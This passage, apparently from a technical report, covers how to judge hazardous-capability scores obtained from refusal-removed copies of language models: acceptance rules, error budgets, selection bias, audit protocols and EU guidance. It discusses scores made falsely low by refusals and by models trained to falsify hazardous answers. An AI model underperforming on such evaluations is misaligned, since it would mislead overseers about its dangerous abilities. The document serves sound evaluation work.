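Carleo and colleagues are unusual in stating a rule for accepting a copy before measuring what it can do. They accepted a refusal-ablated coding model only if it met three conditions on held-out prompts:

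- it refused at most 5% of harmful prompts
- its perplexity on harmless prompts stayed within 0.5 of the original's
- its free-form answers were still valid and plausible Python.

If a copy failed any of these, they adjusted the edit and tried again.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on a geometric average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and a damaged model usually has a higher perplexity on ordinary text than the original model.

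Perplexity is closely related to teacher-forced divergence. If both models score the same text, the average drop in log-probability per token is the logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities. A fixed limit of 0.5 therefore allows very different amounts of change, depending on where the original starts:

| Original's perplexity | Highest perplexity allowed | Drop in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
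| 10 | 10.5 | 0.05 nats |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.12 nats |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.22 nats |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.37 nats |

The last row is realistic, because models assign very high probabilities to their own answers. In Young's study, the original Gemma-4-31B had a perplexity of about 1.12 on its own answers. The copy that diverged most among Young's 42 main models had a perplexity of about 1.48 on the same text, so it would have passed. A limit on the ratio of the copy's perplexity to the original's would be equally strict whatever the original's perplexity.

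Carleo and colleagues don't derive the 5% or the 0.5, but the rule suited their purpose, which was to rule out damage as the cause of a low success rate. With a refusal rate of 5%, a model that succeeds 80% of the time when it answers would lose 4 points. Their smallest and largest copies differed by at least 40 points, so a 4-point error could not have changed their conclusion. The rule would be too loose for an evaluator whose decision depends on a difference of 3 points.

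They also applied the rule before compressing the copies to 4 bits for the main experiment, so it did not cover the exact files they tested and could not detect any ability lost in compression. The comparison between original and copy was still fair because they compressed the original models the same way.

### No cut-off has been calibrated against hazardous scores

To calibrate a cut-off, evaluators would need copies of models whose true ability they know, such as copies trained to refuse mathematics. For each copy, they would record the check results and the error in its score, then find the cut-off below which the errors stay acceptably small. No published study seems to do this for a hazardous-capability score or any close substitute.

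Justifying a cut-off would take many copies of models with refusal removed. If 59 copies passed the cut-off and all had scores within 3 points of their true values, evaluators could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar copies that pass would also be within 3 points. Fewer copies would support a weaker claim, and the result would hold only for similar models and similar ways of removing refusal.

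Young's correlations between divergence and capability are the closest available evidence for setting a divergence limit, but they come from harmless benchmarks and were weak or absent even there. A large calibration study might therefore fail to find a limit that is both safe and usable.

### Deriving the threshold from the decision

Evaluators usually measure a hazardous capability to decide whether to act, such as by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The threshold is the score at which they would act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's description of "early warning" tests, which have an alert threshold set below the critical level. The company says it may adjust the alert threshold if its "safety buffer" becomes too small. Another model's score can also serve as the threshold. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained gpt-oss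 models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and found that the retrained models scored lower in aggregate. If the comparison model refuses some of the questions, its refusals lower its score and therefore the threshold, so evaluators have to count them too.

The quantity to compare with the line is the original's estimated ability, not the copy's raw score:

estimated ability = observed score / (1 − refusal rate) + accuracy lost to the edit

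The copy in the first section refused 10% of the questions and scored 67.5% overall, or 75% on the questions it answered. If parity checks suggest that the edit lowered its accuracy on answered questions by 5 points, the original model's estimated ability is 80%. If the threshold for concern is 78%, the raw score is more than 10 points below it, but the estimated ability is above it.

Each term in the estimate has its own uncertainty. Suppose the hazardous test had 400 questions, of which the copy refused 40 and got 270 of the other 360 right, and that the 5-point loss comes from 500 harmless questions, on which the copy lost 38 correct answers and gained 13. Labelling errors could put the true refusal rate between 8% and 13%, and the copy might have lost up to 5 points more on hazardous tasks than on harmless ones.

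| Source of uncertainty | Best estimate | Effect on estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of hazardous questions | 75% when answering | −4.5 to +4.5 points |
| Sampling of harmless questions | 5 points lost | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Errors in labelling refusals | 10% refused | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Extra loss on hazardous tasks | none | 0 to +5 |

The two sampling errors are independent, so they combine to about ±5.3 points (the square root of the sum of their squares). The other two errors could be systematic, so it is safer to add them in full. The original model's ability then lies between about 73% and 93%.

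This range includes the line at 78%, so the test does not establish whether the model has crossed it. An evaluator who considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm should act as if it had. Having people read all 400 responses would remove most of the labelling error. Adding more harmless questions would narrow the second row of the table but not the last, which contributes most to the upper end of the range.

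### How distance from the line changes the checks

The further the score lies from the line, the larger the errors that evaluators can tolerate. To conclude that the original is below 78%, they have to show that everything they haven't corrected for fits between the copy's accuracy when answering and the line:

| Observed score | Refusal rate | Accuracy when answering | Room below the 78% line |
|---|---|---|---|
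| 40% | 10% | 44.4% | 33.6 points |
| 60% | 10% | 66.7% | 11.3 points |
| 67.5% | 10% | 75.0% | 3.0 points |
| 67.5% | 1% | 68.2% | 9.8 points |

The room has to cover sampling error, damage from the edit and any extra loss on hazardous tasks. In the third row, the sampling error on 400 questions is larger than the room, so no parity result, however precise, could show that the original is below the line. In the first row, the edit could have lowered the copy's score by more than 25 points without changing the conclusion, so it hardly matters whether the copy's KL was 0.05 or 0.2.

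The second row shows how to derive a parity margin. With 400 questions, sampling error accounts for about 4.9 of the 11.3 points. If the evaluator reserves 3 points for extra loss on hazardous tasks, about 3 remain for damage on harmless ones. The parity check therefore needs a margin of 3 points, which requires about 950 questions if the models disagree on 10% of them. If the threshold were 90%, the same copy would have 12 more points of room, and the check would need far fewer questions.

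A score above the threshold needs less support, because correcting for refusals, hedges and damage would only raise the estimate further. If the threshold were 60%, the evaluator could compare it directly with the raw score of 67.5% (95% interval about 63% to 72%). Only errors that inflate the score could undermine the conclusion, mainly ability the copy gained in further training and overly generous grading.

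A score below the capability threshold is harder to defend than one above it because anything that lowers scores could explain it. The evaluator has to limit refusals, hedges, collateral damage and poor effort all at once, and can't directly measure how much more capability the modified model lost on hazardous tasks than on others. A low score is also the result that matters most for a safety case based on inability, so loose cut-offs are more dangerous when a test doesn't find the capability than when it does.

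A wide gap between a score and the threshold protects only against errors of ordinary size. Training a model to falsify hazardous answers could lower the score of its refusal-removed copy by 50 points or more, so even a very low score needs expert grading and information from the developer about such training.

### How selection weakens a check

A check is less informative if someone used its result to choose the copy. Suppose software produces 100 edited copies of a model, each with a true refusal rate of 10% on harmful prompts. If their refusal counts on a set of 100 prompts vary independently, the copy with the fewest refusals will typically show only about 3, but it will refuse about 10 of 100 new prompts. Copies tested on the same prompts tend to refuse the same ones, so the bias is usually smaller in practice, but the chosen copy's count still tends to be too low. Choosing the copy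 with the lowest KL divergence makes its measured divergence too low in the same way.

Across the 42 main models, Young found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the software's refusal count on the selection prompts and the refusal rate on held-out prompts. The selection prompts were therefore informative, but often not enough to pick the best method. Young compared 12 sets of copies, each made from one model with four or five methods. The method that looked best on the selection prompts was also best on the held-out prompts in only 7 sets, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

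Part of this gap arises because the software counted refusal phrases, while Young's held-out results came from a judge. The two measures could even move in opposite directions. For one method, the software's count rose by an average of 20 refusals per 100 from the older to the newer release of a model, while the judged rate on held-out prompts changed little overall.

Chance in the search adds more variation. The median change in refusal between Young's two random seeds was 9.4 points, and for one method, the second seed erased a 14.2-point difference between the two small models. If a copy gets 80% of questions right when it answers, a 9.4-point shift in refusal moves its score by about 7.5 points. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an audit of another copy made from the same model by the same method.

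Retrying until a copy passes is also a form of selection. Suppose every copy has a true refusal rate of 10%, and the rule allows at most 5 refusals in 100 prompts. A single copy passes about 6% of the time, but at least one of ten independent copies passes about 45% of the time. The remedy is to choose the copy on one set of prompts, check it once on another, and report how many versions and attempts came before. If the copy fails the final check, the next one needs new prompts.

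Held-out prompts can accidentally overlap with the selection prompts because public test sets reuse prompts from one another. Young found that 44 of the 972 held-out harmful prompts matched prompts in the dataset used for the search, 36 of them exactly. When Young left these out, two of the differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant.

### A minimal audit protocol

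Young proposes a minimal protocol for auditing how well a model's refusal survives removal. A capability evaluator has a different question, but each requirement has a use in measurement:

| Young's requirement | Use in a capability test |
|---|---|
| At least one direction-based method and one of a broader kind | Different methods may do different damage, so the best copy gives a closer lower bound |
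| Two or more random seeds for each method | Shows how much the score depends on a lucky or unlucky copy |
| Held-out prompts from more than one source | Keeps one unusual prompt set from deciding the refusal rate |
| At least two automatic judges, with people labelling a sample | Puts a size on the labelling error |
| Results at more than one divergence limit | Shows whether a strict limit left refusals that lower the score |
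| Whole-answer divergence and capability tests | Can reveal damage that first-token KL misses |

Young's study met its own requirement for several seeds only on the two small models. Young also notes that such an audit would not cover randomly sampled answers, reasoning modes or further training. The protocol also does not check whether the hazardous answers are correct, so evaluators have to add expert grading for a capability test.

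### What official guidance requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* has the most detailed official requirements. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluation teams access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They also agree to fund enough engineering work to find and fix bugs or refusals that could lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

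The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse it. It also requires evaluations to be accurate, relevant outside the test and reproducible. Its examples of evidence for accuracy include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, agreement between annotators, and repeat runs with stronger or weaker safety measures. The Code's appendix on evaluations sets no numerical limit for refusals, divergence or lost ability.

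A falsely low score is especially risky under the Code's provision for "similarly safe" models, which lets companies skip independent external evaluation. A company can treat a new model as similarly safe if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher than an approved reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Refusals could lower the new model's score enough to meet this condition. The Code does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which supports deriving the margin from the sources of error, as in the worked example.

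National institutes have so far issued guidance on good practice but no pass marks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. It advises that evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability may need to revise their prompts over several runs to reduce refusals. It recommends recording what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. It also recommends comparing automatic scoring with human judgement on a representative sample. The guide does not cover tests of refusal itself or the interpretation of results, so it does not say how much refusal is acceptable in a capability score.

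The guide builds on a draft from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

Developers differ in how much they report on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' published testing methods with the Code's requirements. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI mentioned them but didn't specify which tests used them. The entry for Google DeepMind lists other methods but no helpful-only version, and the entries for the other five companies list no methods.

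### What to report and when to accept the score

Readers can judge a copy's score only if the evaluator publishes enough to rebuild the estimate. A report should include:

- the general type of refusal removal, the number of versions and attempts, and the rule for choosing among them
- confirmation that the checks and the capability test used the same file, numerical precision, system prompt and reasoning mode
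- refusals, hedges and unfinished answers on the capability test itself, and the worst cell of the held-out audit, with the labelling method and its agreement with people
- the direction, length and prompt set of any divergence measurement, along with the noise floor
- the score change and its interval on each harmless benchmark, and the parity margin set in advance
- the number of hazardous answers that experts graded and the share they found correct
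- the raw score, the accuracy when answering, the estimated ability with its range, and the line of concern.

The evaluator can then accept the score, accept it only as a lower bound, or reject it. The verdict depends on which conclusion the score is meant to support, so the same copy of the model can be good enough for one line of concern but not for another.

Accepting the score means treating the corrected figure and its range as an estimate of the original's ability. To justify this, the copy has to score neither meaningfully lower nor meaningfully higher than the original on harmless tasks close to the hazardous ones. Its remaining refusals have to be few or well counted, and experts have to find that its answers are real attempts. The evaluator also needs some evidence that the copy loses no more ability on hazardous prompts than on harmless ones, or a range wide enough to allow for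 a larger loss. A score can support the claim that a model is below a line only if it meets these conditions and its whole range is below the line.

A copy that falls short on some of these points can still provide a lower bound for the original model if nothing suggests that removing refusal added ability. This applies to the copy in the example. Its raw score puts the original above a 60% threshold but can't show that the original is below a 78% threshold.

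The evaluator should reject the score if it could be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction. This can happen when the copy has had further training on tasks like those in the test and also refuses some of them, or when the checks and the test used different files. After a rejection, the original model's ability remains unknown until the evaluator can test a better copy or a helpful-only version from the developer. Until then, a safety case can't count that ability as low.
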